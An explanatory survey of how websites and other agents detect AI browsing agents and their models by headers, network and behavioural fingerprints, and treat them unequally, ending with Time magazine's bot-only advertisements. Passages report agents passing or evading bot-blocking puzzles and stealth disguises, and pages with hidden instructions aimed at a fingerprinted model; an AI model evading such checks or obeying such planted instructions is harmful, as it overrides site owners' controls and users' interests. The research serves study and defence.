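# How websites, sellers and other agents treat AI agents differently by model or provider

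## What a website or another agent can know about the agent it faces

An AI agent is a system in which a language model takes actions for a user, such as browsing websites, filling in forms or buying things. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity all offer such agents. The counterparty is the website, seller, platform or other agent that the agent deals with. Counterparties can often tell that a visitor is an agent, and sometimes which company provides it. A shop might then turn the agent away, show it a different page or quote it a different price, and another agent might bargain harder with it. How far counterparties can do this depends on what they can find out about the agent.

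### One request, from the user to the shop

Suppose someone asks an agent to find waterproof walking boots in size 39 for under €120 and put a pair in the basket. The request goes to the provider, the company that offers the agent, and never reaches the shop. The shop instead receives separate pieces of information through layers of software that different companies may have built.

The language model decides what to do. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model gets standing instructions, a list of tools and a view of the current page, which may be the page's underlying code, an annotated screenshot or both. The model responds with a tool call, roughly "click this button" or "type these words in the search box". The shop doesn't see this exchange either, but its logs show which words the agent searched for and which boots it opened, in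 what order. If the agent writes to the seller to ask about a discount, the shop also has a sample of the model's writing.

The harness, the software that shows the model pages and carries out its clicks and typing, also leaves traces. A shop can record them with a script on its pages that logs keystrokes, scrolling and mouse movements. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent pastes text into a field with a keyboard shortcut, while Anthropic's Claude for Chrome normally fills the field in one step without any keystrokes. Some agents scroll by jumping straight to an item, and others move down the page in short bursts. People type far more slowly and much less regularly than any of the agents.

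The agent's browser sends the shop a request for each page, along with labelled lines called headers. The software developer Simon Willison captured a full set when he told ChatGPT agent to visit a test page on his own site (Willison 2025, *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*). The user-agent string, the line in which a browser or bot states what it is, was the one that Chrome sends on a Mac, but another header gave the operating system as Linux. The headers also included a cryptographic signature in the name of chatgpt.com. A shop would have received the same headers, and if it had checked only the user-agent string, it would have taken the agent for a person using a Mac.

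Scripts can also use the browser to read the computer's screen size, time zone, installed fonts and number of processor cores. In the trials by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 cores and a single font, Calibri, which would be an unusual combination on a personal computer.

A website can also see the network address each request comes from. The way a browser sets up its encrypted connection can serve as a fingerprint, because it varies with the software. An agent that runs in its provider's data centre uses the provider's addresses, which reveal little about the customer. OpenAI tells site operators that its published addresses identify a network it runs, not a particular user. An agent that runs on the user's own computer uses a home connection, often with an ordinary Chrome user-agent string, and a website can't distinguish it from its owner by those two traits alone.

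The shop may still know who that owner is. If the agent works inside a logged-in account, the shop has the owner's name, delivery address and order history, but may not know that software is doing the clicking. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, now lets its customers see when a recognised AI assistant signs in and for which account, according to its *Changelog*. Assistants that Cloudflare does not recognise "appear as ordinary traffic".

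An agent may have much less evidence than a website about the agent it faces. Two agents that negotiate by message exchange only text, so neither can watch the other's mouse movements or measure its screen. Each has only the other's wording, reply speed and whatever name it gives. Direct software connections can provide better proof of which agent is calling. Companies whose services plug into ChatGPT can check a certificate to confirm that the call comes from ChatGPT. The certificate doesn't identify the user, so OpenAI advises these companies to have the user log in separately.

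### Model, provider and harness

Willison's log doesn't include a model name. The signature shows that the request came from chatgpt.com, and so from OpenAI, but OpenAI could change the model behind the product without changing any headers. The model, provider and harness can each change independently.

Anthropic's *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* describes two ways for Claude to use the web. It can work in a built-in browser, which is separate from the user's own and has none of the user's logins unless the user imports them. It can also work through an extension in the user's own Chrome, where the user's accounts are already logged in. The same model would therefore appear to the boot shop as an unknown visitor in the first case and as a returning customer in the second.

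Conversely, some products run on several models. Cloudflare offers developers a service for calling models from more than a dozen providers. A company that built a shopping assistant on it could use a cheap model for product search and a stronger one from another firm for checkout, and the shop would see the same browser throughout. The browser can come from yet another company. Browserbase, for example, rents out browsers that run on its servers and documents how to have Claude control one.

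A report that a shop "treats Claude differently" could be about the model, Anthropic as a company, or one browser extension. Most of what a shop can observe is about the extension.

### Declared, verified and inferred identity

A declared identity is what an agent or its provider states about itself, most often in the user-agent string. It is easy to fake. Netlify, a web hosting company, reminds its customers that the string is optional and that a visitor can set it to anything, but still uses it to sort all incoming traffic. Agents more often fail to declare an identity than fake one. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, studied 18 AI chatbots and found that many fetch pages using the user-agent strings of ordinary browsers, and that some of these rotate through several strings.

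Verification means that the counterparty can check the declaration against something hard to forge. The older method is to compare the visitor's network address with a list that the provider publishes. The newer one is Web Bot Auth, the signing method behind the chatgpt.com lines in Willison's log. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" as one that an end user generally directs and whose infrastructure or remote browser platform signs the requests, so the signer may be neither the provider nor the maker of the model. For example, one entry in Cloudflare's directory of bots covers a browser service that many of its customers use for their agents. A shop that verifies this signature can tell which browser service the agent is using, but not whose agent it is.

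Inferred identity is what the counterparty concludes from technical traces or behaviour, regardless of what the visitor declares. Using traits that the visitor did not offer as identification is called fingerprinting. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished seven agents from one another and from people almost without error. But many of the traits it used come from the harness rather than the model. Skyvern, an open-source agent, leaves 10 milliseconds between keystrokes because its programmers hard-coded that delay, which would stay the same if someone swapped the model. Whether a counterparty can identify the model behind the harness is a separate and harder question.

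### Crawlers, fetchers and browsing agents

Much of the published evidence about "AI bots" concerns software that never shops for anyone. Wang and colleagues sort AI bots into four classes. Training crawlers collect pages from which companies train models. Search crawlers build an index that a chatbot can consult later. User-requested fetchers retrieve a page at the moment somebody asks a question that needs it. Browsing agents operate a browser, with clicks and typing, to get a task done. Only the browsing agent could put the boots in the basket. The large companies give most of these separate names:

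| Company | Training crawler | Search crawler | User-requested fetcher | Browsing agent on the company's servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | ChatGPT's cloud browser, signed as chatgpt.com |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Claude-Agent |
| Google | No separate crawler; sites opt out under the name Google-Extended | Googlebot | Google-NotebookLM and others | Google-Agent |

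Website owners use these names in robots.txt, a text file at the root of a site that lists which bots may visit which pages. An owner can ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from the whole site with two lines, "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /". Bots can ignore the file. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* calls compliance "honour-based" and warns owners not to treat the file as a security boundary. To keep a bot out, an owner has to recognise it and block it at the server or firewall.

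Even among companies that publish their bots' names, compliance with robots.txt varies by type of bot. Anthropic states that its training crawler, search crawler and user-requested fetcher all honour the file. OpenAI honours it for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, but writes that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person initiated the request. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* dates the removal of OpenAI's earlier wording to 9 December 2025. Google says that its user-triggered fetchers, including Google-Agent, generally ignore robots.txt. An agent in the user's own Chrome typically sends no bot name that a robots.txt rule could match.

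Seiden and colleagues found that once a search engine had indexed a site, robots.txt rules, or even taking the site offline, did little to keep its content out of chatbots' answers.

### Access, content, price and behaviour

A counterparty that has recognised an agent can treat it unequally in four ways. The simplest is to refuse or restrict access, with an error page, a puzzle meant for humans or a block on certain pages. Cloudflare (2026) made one such block the default for new customers from 15 September 2026. The block stops bots that Cloudflare classes as "Agent", including both user-requested fetchers and browsing agents, from opening pages that carry advertisements, but it lets search crawlers open them.

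Differences in content are harder for an agent to detect, because it gets a page and has no reason to suspect that others get a different one. Serving different content at the same address depending on who asks is called cloaking, and it takes little skill. Seiden and colleagues did it for research with 20 websites that gave every visiting scraper its own version of the facts. One scraper might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. When a chatbot later repeated one of these cities, the researchers could tell which scraper had supplied it. Some differences in content are harmless or even helpful. For example, Netlify suggests that sites send a simplified, ready-made page to visitors whose software cannot run scripts.

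Unequal prices for access are easy to confuse with unequal prices for products. A site may charge a bot to read a page that people read for free. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* reports that Cloudflare has announced a tool that could let sites charge whichever visitors they choose, human or bot. A shop may also charge more for a product when a particular agent comes to buy it. If the higher price doesn't reflect a higher cost, that is price discrimination, and the user would pay the difference, perhaps without ever learning of it.

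The last kind is behaviour, meaning how the counterparty acts during the interaction. A seller's agent might concede less to a buyer's agent that it classifies as a weak negotiator, or cooperate more readily with a copy of itself. Outcomes can therefore differ even when every agent sees the same page and list price.

### Different from humans, or different from each other

A shop may treat agents differently from humans, or it may treat one company's agent differently from another's. People often offer evidence of one as if it proved the other. Cloudflare's default on pages with advertisements is a clear example of only the first, because it applies to every agent that Cloudflare recognises.

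On 4 November 2026, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* announced new controls over "personal agents" that let site owners set a separate rule for each of the most common ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* shows site owners how to use the menu to let OpenAI's agent in. The same menu would let an owner admit OpenAI's agent and block a competitor's. The existence of these controls doesn't show how anyone has set them.

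Figures on robots.txt come closer, because site owners have to name the bots they single out there. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, gives the share of the sites it crawled that bar each bot from the whole site: 41.3% for the crawler of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 38.5% for ByteDance's and about 38% for OpenAI's GPTBot. These differences are small. The figures also cover bots that gather data in bulk, so they are very weak evidence of how a shop would treat a shopping agent.

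Unequal results can also arise when nobody meant to single out a company. A shop that blocks all traffic from data centres would stop ChatGPT's cloud browser but let through Claude in a customer's own Chrome, which from outside would look like a preference for Anthropic. If a site's robots.txt bars ChatGPT-User and Claude-User in identical words, Anthropic's fetcher stays away but OpenAI's may fetch the page anyway, so ChatGPT can read a page that Claude cannot. To show that a counterparty discriminates by company, a tester would have to send the same request from the same kind of browser and network, and change only the identity.

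Security, server load and advertising give websites reasons to be wary of any agent, while contracts and rivalry give them reasons to treat agents differently by provider. Wang and colleagues note that the abilities that make agents useful also help people who test stolen passwords or buy up scarce goods for resale. Bots add to server load even when they behave well, and Galilee, Papper and Galloni, in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, count billions of requests for pages that had not changed since the last visit. Sites also lose advertising revenue when an agent reads a page for its user, because advertisers pay to reach people. A site that has a deal with one AI company has reason to admit that company's bots and not others', and Cloudflare lists "existing agreements" among the grounds for letting a crawler in. A shop or platform with its own AI assistant could lose customers to a competitor's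 agent, however well that agent behaves.

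## Experiments that identify an agent or its model from how it browses

Wang and colleagues could tell seven browsing agents apart, but each agent had its own harness, so the harness alone could have been enough to identify it. Three other groups published related experiments in 2026. The four studies varied different parts of the agent, so together they give a better indication of which parts make it identifiable.

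*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several small open models, through the same agent software on the same tasks, so that only the model changed. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) did nearly the reverse, testing six agent systems, three of which ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) looked only at what a site can read from a visitor's connection and browser, not at behaviour.

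| Study | Candidates | What the classifier names | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models in one harness | The model | Clicks, keys, scrolling and their timing |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents, and people | The product | Browser properties and behaviour |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 agent systems, 3 crawlers, and people | The agent system | Request timing, connection, headers and behaviour |
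| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents, 3 browser-automation tools, and people | The tool | Network address, connection and browser properties |

In all four studies, the researchers ran the agents themselves and wrote the scripts that tracked them, including on Amazon's pages. The studies therefore show that a website could identify agents this way, but not that any website does. None of them relies on the wording of what an agent writes, which is the main clue another agent would have in a negotiation.

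### From a visit to a guess

Lugoloobi and colleagues gave each model 1,050 tasks. On Wikipedia, the model had to answer questions that required several articles, and on Amazon it had to find a product that fit a description and add it to the basket. The harness, an open-source library called Midscene.js, sends the model a screenshot, receives an action and carries it out in a browser.

A script in each page logs every click, key press, scroll and change of page, with its time to the millisecond. Suppose an agent is shopping for the walking boots from the previous section. Apart from the letters it types, the log records a click on the search box at 5 seconds, Enter at 8, a click on a product at 14, a scroll at 17 and a click on the basket button at 25.

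A program then turns this log into numbers called features. The gaps between events are 3, 6, 3 and 8 seconds, so the average gap is 5 seconds, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the gaps vary, is about 2.1 seconds. The average gap between clicks is 10 seconds, and one click in three is on a link. The study uses 41 such features, including how widely the clicks are spread over the screen, how far down a page the agent scrolls and how often it goes back.

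The last step is a classifier, a program trained on visits whose model the researchers already know. The best-performing one, XGBoost, combines up to a few hundred small decision trees. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the average gap between clicks is over eight seconds and, if so, whether most clicks landed on links. The results raise the scores of some models and lower those of others. Training adds trees one at a time, each correcting some of the remaining errors. For a new visit, the classifier adds up the scores from all the trees and picks the model with the highest total.

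The other three studies go through the same steps with different features and similar tree-based classifiers.

### How often the guess is right

All four studies report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of visits attributed to a model that came from it. Recall is the share of that model's visits that the classifier correctly identifies. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so the score is low if either one is low. With 14 equally common models, random guessing would score about 0.07.

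The figure of up to 96% in the abstract of *Known By Their Actions* comes from a single model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The lowest result was 45%, for the small model GLM-4.6V-Flash on one set of Amazon tasks. The averages over all 14 models are between 73% and 79%.

| F1 (%) | Wikipedia, 2WikiMultiHop | Wikipedia, FRAMES | Amazon, WebShop | Amazon, DeepShop |
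|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 96 | 97 | 93 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 78 | 69 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71 | 69 | 66 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 75 | 71 | 59 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 71 | 65 | 45 | 73 |
| Average of all 14 | 79 | 75 | 74 | 73 |

The Amazon columns matter most for a shop. In those columns, the large American companies' models in the table score between 59% and 75%, which is far above chance but still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one visitor.

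Lugoloobi and colleagues found no significant relation between how often a model answers the FRAMES questions correctly and how easy it is to identify. This suggests that the classifier does more than separate capable models from weak ones. Claude Opus 4.6 got 88% of the answers right and was moderately identifiable. UI-TARS-1.5, a small model specialised in operating screens, got about 3% right and was among the easiest to identify.

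Accuracy depends heavily on the number of candidate models. The average F1 was about 0.97 with two models, but with all 14 it was 0.78 on a set of Wikipedia tasks and 0.74 on a set of Amazon tasks. A real site would meet more than 14 models. Accuracy also improves over the course of a visit, with average F1 rising from 0.27 after 10 events to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for complete visits. A shop would therefore have almost no browsing data for adapting its first page to the model, unless it could recognise the visitor from an earlier session.

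### Why timing matters most

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that timing features affected the classifier's scores most: how much the gaps between events vary, the average gap between clicks, and the delay before the first action.

The timing of an agent's actions probably helps identify its model because the gap a website sees between two actions includes the model's response time. During that gap, the harness takes a screenshot, sends it to the model, and waits while the model reads it and writes a reply. A model that reasons at length before each click therefore leaves longer gaps than one that answers in a few words. The click itself looks much the same whichever model chose it.

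But the gap also depends on the computers that run the model, so the classifier might be identifying a data centre. To test this, the researchers ran three open models on two serving programs. A classifier trained on visits with one program scored 0.83 to 0.84 on visits with the other, so the fingerprint doesn't come only from the serving software. It still scored 0.70 to 0.73 with the timing features removed.

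This leaves the question open for commercial models, because the researchers did not vary the hardware or the location of the servers and collected each model's visits only once. If a company's service was slow during those days, its model would have looked slow in both the training and test visits, and the scores could be somewhat higher than a shop would get a month later.

### Model, harness or product

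The harness matters as much as the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with six models in a second harness, Browser Use, which gives the model the text of the page as well as a screenshot. The classifier scored about 0.80 to 0.83 when trained and tested within either harness. When trained on one harness and tested on the other, it scored between 0.10 and 0.21, close to the 0.17 expected from guessing among six models. Learning how GPT-5.4 browses through Midscene.js did not help the classifier recognise GPT-5.4 in Browser Use.

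Training on visits from both harnesses brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. So a site needs examples from every combination it wants to recognise, but not a fingerprint that works everywhere. Classifiers also did poorly on websites they weren't trained on, scoring only 26% to 30% when trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the other way round. That would matter little to a shop, since it can collect training data from visits to its own pages.

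Visitors do not usually announce their model, so the shop would have to run the agents itself to get labelled examples. The main collection took about three days and cost $2,890 in commercial model fees. Retraining the classifier took about three seconds. A large retailer could easily afford this, though it would have to repeat the collection as models and harnesses change.

Kang and colleagues ran three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. They also ran agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on those companies' own models. Each of the six systems went through seven test pages 30 times, and 30 people went through them once each. Some pages contained oddities that might reveal how an agent reads a page, such as a button that appears only when the pointer hovers over a panel, or a quiz whose buttons have the wrong answer names in the underlying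 code.

The classifier identified every run correctly from behaviour alone. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern shared a model, so the differences between them must come from their frameworks. For example, Skyvern entered text without pressing any keys, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI differed in both model and harness, so the experiment can't show which of the two made them identifiable.

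With 30 runs per system, a score of 100% is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10% for any one system. The test pages may also have made the task easier by providing a clue that an ordinary shop would not have. Four of the six systems skipped the last scenario in all 30 runs, and the list of pages visited is one of the features used to identify them.

Wang and colleagues measured how much their classifier's performance depends on the task. They built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum, sent each of their seven agents through it 1,000 times, and had 56 students do the same tasks. The classifier used 50 behavioural features and 418 browser features. With the behavioural features alone, it reached an F1 of 0.999 on tasks it had seen in training. When they trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the score dropped to 0.80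 for the forum, 0.74 for the shop and 0.63 for the flight booking. Adding the browser features raised these scores to between 0.93 and 0.97.

Claude also browsed differently in different harnesses. Wang and colleagues tested Claude for Chrome, which usually pressed no keys and whose pointer jumped straight to each thing it clicked. Kang and colleagues ran Claude through a different Anthropic tool, where it typed character by character and moved the pointer from one click to the next. A shop that learnt to recognise Claude in one tool could easily miss it in the other.

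### Browser and network fingerprints

The 418 browser features alone did much worse than behaviour, with an F1 of 0.80. Nearly all the errors involved Browser Use, Claude for Chrome and the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's browser. These three produced identical fingerprints on the same Mac because the fingerprint described the computer and its browser, not the agent. The students used their own computers, so none shared a fingerprint with an agent in the study, but Wang and colleagues warn that a person and an agent could share one in practice.

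Behaviour distinguishes an agent running on someone's laptop from the laptop's owner. The students left 120 milliseconds between keystrokes on average, with a standard deviation of 79. Among the agents that pressed keys one by one, the slowest averaged less than 10 milliseconds and varied by less than one millisecond. The students also moved the mouse in continuous curves, which none of the seven agents did.

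Fayolle and colleagues tested how well a site can identify agents without watching their behaviour. They sent six agents and several older automation tools to their own websites in January and February 2026 and trained a classifier on one type of evidence at a time.

| Evidence | F1 |
|---|---|
| Network address and its owner | 0.54 |
| Set-up of the encrypted connection (TLS) | 0.42 |
| Both of these | 0.79 |
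| Browser properties | 0.93 |
| Everything | 0.99 |

The TLS evidence is the list of supported encryption methods that a visitor's software sends in the first message of an encrypted connection. ChatGPT Agent, which ran in OpenAI's cloud, sent a list that no other tool sent, so the classifier recognised all its visits from the list alone. Agents on the researchers' own computers sent the same lists as ordinary Chrome. Switching an agent to a different model had no significant effect, which makes sense because the browser, not the model, sets up the connection.

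Agents in the cloud were generally easier to tell apart than agents on a user's computer, because a cloud service tends to run many copies of one set-up. For example, ChatGPT Agent always had the same unusual screen size, and Skyvern's cloud version reported 32 processor cores. The near-perfect combined score needs some caution, because all the local tools ran on two Linux laptops and the researchers made all 40 human visits on the same machines.

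Network evidence can also fail completely. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, the agents running on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had such similar connections and headers that the classifier scored zero for Gemini on both. One trait it used, the preferred order of encryption methods, probably depends on the machine's processor, not the agent.

This evidence has the advantage of arriving early, because a server receives the network address, the TLS message and the headers before it sends any of the page. Time magazine's server checks pick out some companies' agents at this stage. When Kang and colleagues combined all their features, the F1 score passed 0.60 after three requests.

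### Blocking tools, stealth modes and other defences

Wang and colleagues also tested software that websites can already use to keep bots out. They turned on both of Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots on their test site and sent in all seven agents. Only Manus, an agent from Meta, failed to complete its tasks. Cloudflare also stopped some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but those companies' agents were working in a browser on the researchers' computers and carried on.

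Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identifies itself. The researchers' classifier recognised all seven agents, but they had trained it on the same agents and site. The Cloudflare test also covers only the free service and predates the controls for individual agents that the company announced in November.

Fayolle and colleagues set up nine protected copies of a simple website and one unprotected copy. Seven of the protected copies used one type of defence each, such as a robots.txt file, a puzzle for humans or a small computation that the visitor's browser must complete, and the other two combined defences. Most agents failed on at least one protected copy, but OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Claude for Chrome running Sonnet 4.5 got through all nine.

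Claude for Chrome did less well with Opus 4.5, failing one of the puzzles and therefore the combination that included it. Across the experiments, Claude for Chrome refused to attempt that puzzle 20 times, and the researchers report that Claude models sometimes cited safety guidelines against getting past such checks. The same puzzle on the same page admitted one model and kept out another, although the website had not singled out any model.

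Some agents offer a stealth mode meant to make them look less automated, but it often made them look more so. With stealth mode on, the cloud version of Browser Use failed two defences that it had passed with the mode off. Crawl4AI, an open-source tool for collecting web pages, also failed two that it had passed before, though it passed one that had previously stopped it. Crawl4AI's stealth mode changed some of the browser's properties but not others, which produced combinations that real browsers rarely have. Browser Use's traffic came from network addresses with a bad reputation.

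Lugoloobi and colleagues tried two ways of disguising the model. Both made it harder to identify, but a site could largely overcome them by retraining its classifier. Random pauses between actions made a classifier trained on undisturbed visits much less accurate, but retraining it on visits with pauses restored most of the accuracy. The retrained classifier relied more on where the agent clicked and which keys it pressed. Giving four models the same fixed browsing procedure cut the score from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining raised it to 0.96.

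### Models that the classifier has never seen

Almost all the scores so far come from closed-set identification, where every visitor in the test is on a list of known candidates and the classifier only has to pick one. In open-set identification, a visitor may not be on the list, and the right answer is then "none of these". Real websites face the open-set problem because companies keep releasing new models.

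Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether the classifier could detect visits from a model it hadn't been trained on. They left out one model at a time, trained the classifier on the other 13, and gave it a mixture of visits from all 14. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a random visit from the missing model looks less familiar to the classifier than a random visit from a known model. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

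Most models scored above about 0.6. The best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of Wikipedia questions. Seed-2.0-Lite, which was easy to recognise when it was on the list, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, and as low as 0.38. The classifier rated its visits as more like a known model's than many of the known models' own visits.

The gap between the two tasks is expected because a closed-set classifier only learns how the known models differ from one another. If one model pauses for about four seconds before each click and another for about eight, a cutoff of six seconds is enough to separate them. But a new model that pauses for seven seconds would be labeled as the slower of the two, because the classifier has no category for unknown models.

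A classifier trained on a fixed set of models will probably become less useful as new ones are released. Kang and colleagues ran Claude with Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT with GPT-6.1 Sol, and neither model is among the 14 in *Known By Their Actions*. A shop with a classifier for those 14 would probably assign many of the newer models' visits to older ones. Wang and colleagues write that their product classifier also cannot identify an agent it was not trained on, and Kang and colleagues did not test theirs on new agents or new versions of existing ones.

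### From test scores to a shop's visitors

Even with a complete list of models, a classifier can be wrong about many of the visitors it flags if few visitors use the target model. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a shop and 100 of them run on a model that the shop wants to single out. If the classifier correctly flags 90% of those 100 agents and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, it makes 90 correct flags and 45 wrong ones, so about 67% of its flags are correct.

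This imaginary classifier has an F1 score of 0.77, close to the averages that Lugoloobi and colleagues report. If the model's share of visits changes while the classifier stays the same, the result changes a great deal:

| The model's share of 1,000 visits | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

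Every model made the same number of visits in the experiments. In real traffic, a few models probably account for most visits, so flags for a popular model would be more reliable than these tests suggest, and flags for a rare model would be much less reliable.

The example also assumes that all 1,000 visitors are agents. Lugoloobi and colleagues likewise assume that another tool has separated agents from people before their classifier runs. Suppose the shop also has 50,000 human visitors, and the other tool mistakes 1% of them for agents. Another 500 visitors would then reach the classifier, which has no category for people and would assign each of them to some model. The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues did include people and separated them from agents almost perfectly, but with only 56 students and 30 volunteers on test sites.

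How much these errors matter depends on what the site does with the guess. If a shop charged more to 135 customers flagged as using one model, 45 of them would be using something else, and some might complain or leave. Lugoloobi and colleagues are mainly worried about pages with hidden instructions that exploit a known weakness of one model and appear only to visitors the classifier identifies as that model. A wrong guess would harm an attacker less than it would a shop, and someone who checked the page with a different model would probably see nothing unusual.

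## Time magazine's separate pages for some companies' agents

Time magazine's website sends some companies' bots a different page from the one readers see. Since 28 July 2026, some of those pages have carried advertisements that only bots receive. Kin Lane, who writes about APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data), worked out much of the arrangement by requesting the same addresses under different names, as described in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents* (Lane, 2026).

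### What each visitor received

Lane requested articles from time.com using different user-agent strings, first Chrome's and then those of several search engines and AI bots.

| Name sent | Reply from time.com |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Ordinary page |
| Googlebot, Bingbot | Ordinary page |
| Google-Extended | Ordinary page |
| OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Perplexity's crawlers and fetchers | Text version, with an advertisement on about a quarter of pages |
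| Common Crawl's and Meta's crawlers | Refusal |

The text version is in markdown, a plain format that marks headings and links with symbols and leaves out the design, pictures and scripts. In *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, Schmalbach (2026) tried the same thing two days later with an article about morning light. He received 303,235 bytes as Chrome and 13,409 as ClaudeBot, about one twenty-third as much.

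Time treats bots differently from people, and it also treats some companies' bots differently from others', even when the bots do similar jobs. Lane got the text version when posing as GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, but was refused when posing as Meta's crawler. OAI-SearchBot and Googlebot both build search indexes, but only OAI-SearchBot received the text version. Lane found no difference in how Time treated OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity.

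Lane suggests that Time refuses Meta and Common Crawl because it has no commercial relationship with them to protect, and that it shows Googlebot the ordinary page because Google has long punished cloaking. Both are guesses about Time's motives. Lane also doesn't show that Anthropic has a commercial relationship with Time.

The Google-Extended result is misleading because Google-Extended is only a robots.txt label, not Google's training crawler, as Lane describes it. The reply shows how Time's servers respond to a name that no real visitor sends. Lane doesn't mention trying Google-Agent, the name of Google's browsing agent, so it is unclear whether Time treats Google's agents like OpenAI's.

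An agent running in the user's own Chrome browser would probably get the ordinary page, because it usually sends Chrome's user-agent string. Claude could therefore read an advertisement when it fetches a page as Claude-User, but not when it opens the same page through its Chrome extension.

### Advertisements that only bots receive

The first advertisers were Ally Bank, an online bank, and the Project Management Institute, which certifies project managers. Mobian, an advertising technology company, produces the text versions of Time's pages and the advertisements in them. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, Time sells one advertisement per page at an undisclosed premium price. Advertisers can choose pages by topic, date or list, such as the Time100, so the share of pages with an advertisement will vary. Lane doesn't say how many pages the estimate of a quarter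 is based on.

Advertisements made up 41% to 70% of the bytes on the pages that had one. The Project Management Institute's advertisement took up 20 kilobytes on pages of about 30. These figures include tracking links and a block of machine-readable code, so the share of ordinary prose could differ somewhat.

The Ally advertisement appears between the headline and the article. It defines the bank, has two tables of facts with a column for sources, and answers seven questions. The questions resemble ones somebody might ask a chatbot, such as "What online banks have no ATM fees?", and each answer names Ally first. Every request for the page returns a new tracking number, which lets Mobian count each fetch as a separate view. The links to sources carry that number through time.com to Ally's website, so Mobian can also count clicks.

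Each advertisement opens with a line that calls it sponsored content and names the advertiser, although no rule requires this. Lane doubts that the label will reach the person who asked the question. Many AI search systems split a page into passages and retrieve the ones that match a question. If a system split a 20-kilobyte advertisement into ten equal passages, only the first would contain the label, and the other nine would look like Time's own journalism. Mobian also puts hidden markers around each advertisement, but Lane knows of no AI company that has said its software recognises them.

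Oasy, an Amsterdam start-up that sells similar advertisements for other publishers, has tried to fix this by keeping each message and its label together in one passage, as its co-founder Choy Travers explains in The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026). A chatbot could still drop the label when it writes its answer, and Travers considers that the AI company's responsibility.

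Fast Company Middle East's *The next ad market may be built for machines* notes that no settled standard requires AI systems to pass such labels on. It also suggests that an advertisement could sway an agent's choice before the user sees any options. Someone who asked an agent to open a savings account might never learn that an advertisement influenced the choice. So far this is only a possibility, and Digiday reported at the launch that it was unclear whether language models treat such advertisements differently from articles. Mobian's co-founder Jonah Goodhart later called the response "extremely positive" but gave no numbers.

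### A wrong first answer

Lane's first results were wrong. He had made every request with curl, a command-line program for fetching web pages. Time's servers refused the requests he sent under the names GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, so he concluded that Time blocked training crawlers and user-requested fetchers and served advertisements only to search crawlers. When he sent requests under the same names from a Python program, all three received the text version and the advertisements.

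Changing curl's headers made no difference, so Lane concluded that the servers were reacting to the fingerprint of its encrypted connection. A visitor that identifies itself as GPTBot but connects like curl is probably an impostor. Time's delivery network, Fastly, has software that scores such mismatches.

This explanation is plausible, but Lane reached it by elimination and did not test it directly. It is also incomplete, because curl requests that used search crawlers' names did get the text version. Time's servers may check some names more strictly than others.

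Schmalbach also reported refusals for GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, and wrote that Time was choosing bot by bot. He doesn't name the program he used, but his results match those Lane got with curl, so his program probably caused these refusals too. According to MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier*, the technology news site The Register also reproduced the main finding with simulated crawlers.

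### How to audit a site for unequal content

With a small addition to the third step, Lane's corrected method works for any public page:

1. Request the page with an ordinary browser's user-agent string, and record the status code, format and size of the reply.
2. Request the same address under the names of several AI bots and search crawlers, and compare the replies.
3. Repeat the request at least twice under one bot's name, and do the same as a browser. Anything that changes between identical requests, such as Mobian's tracking number, is not a difference between visitors.
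4. Read the site's robots.txt and llms.txt files, and compare the stated rules with what the server did.
5. Repeat all the requests with a second, unrelated program. If the two programs get different results, the site may be reacting to the program and not to the name.

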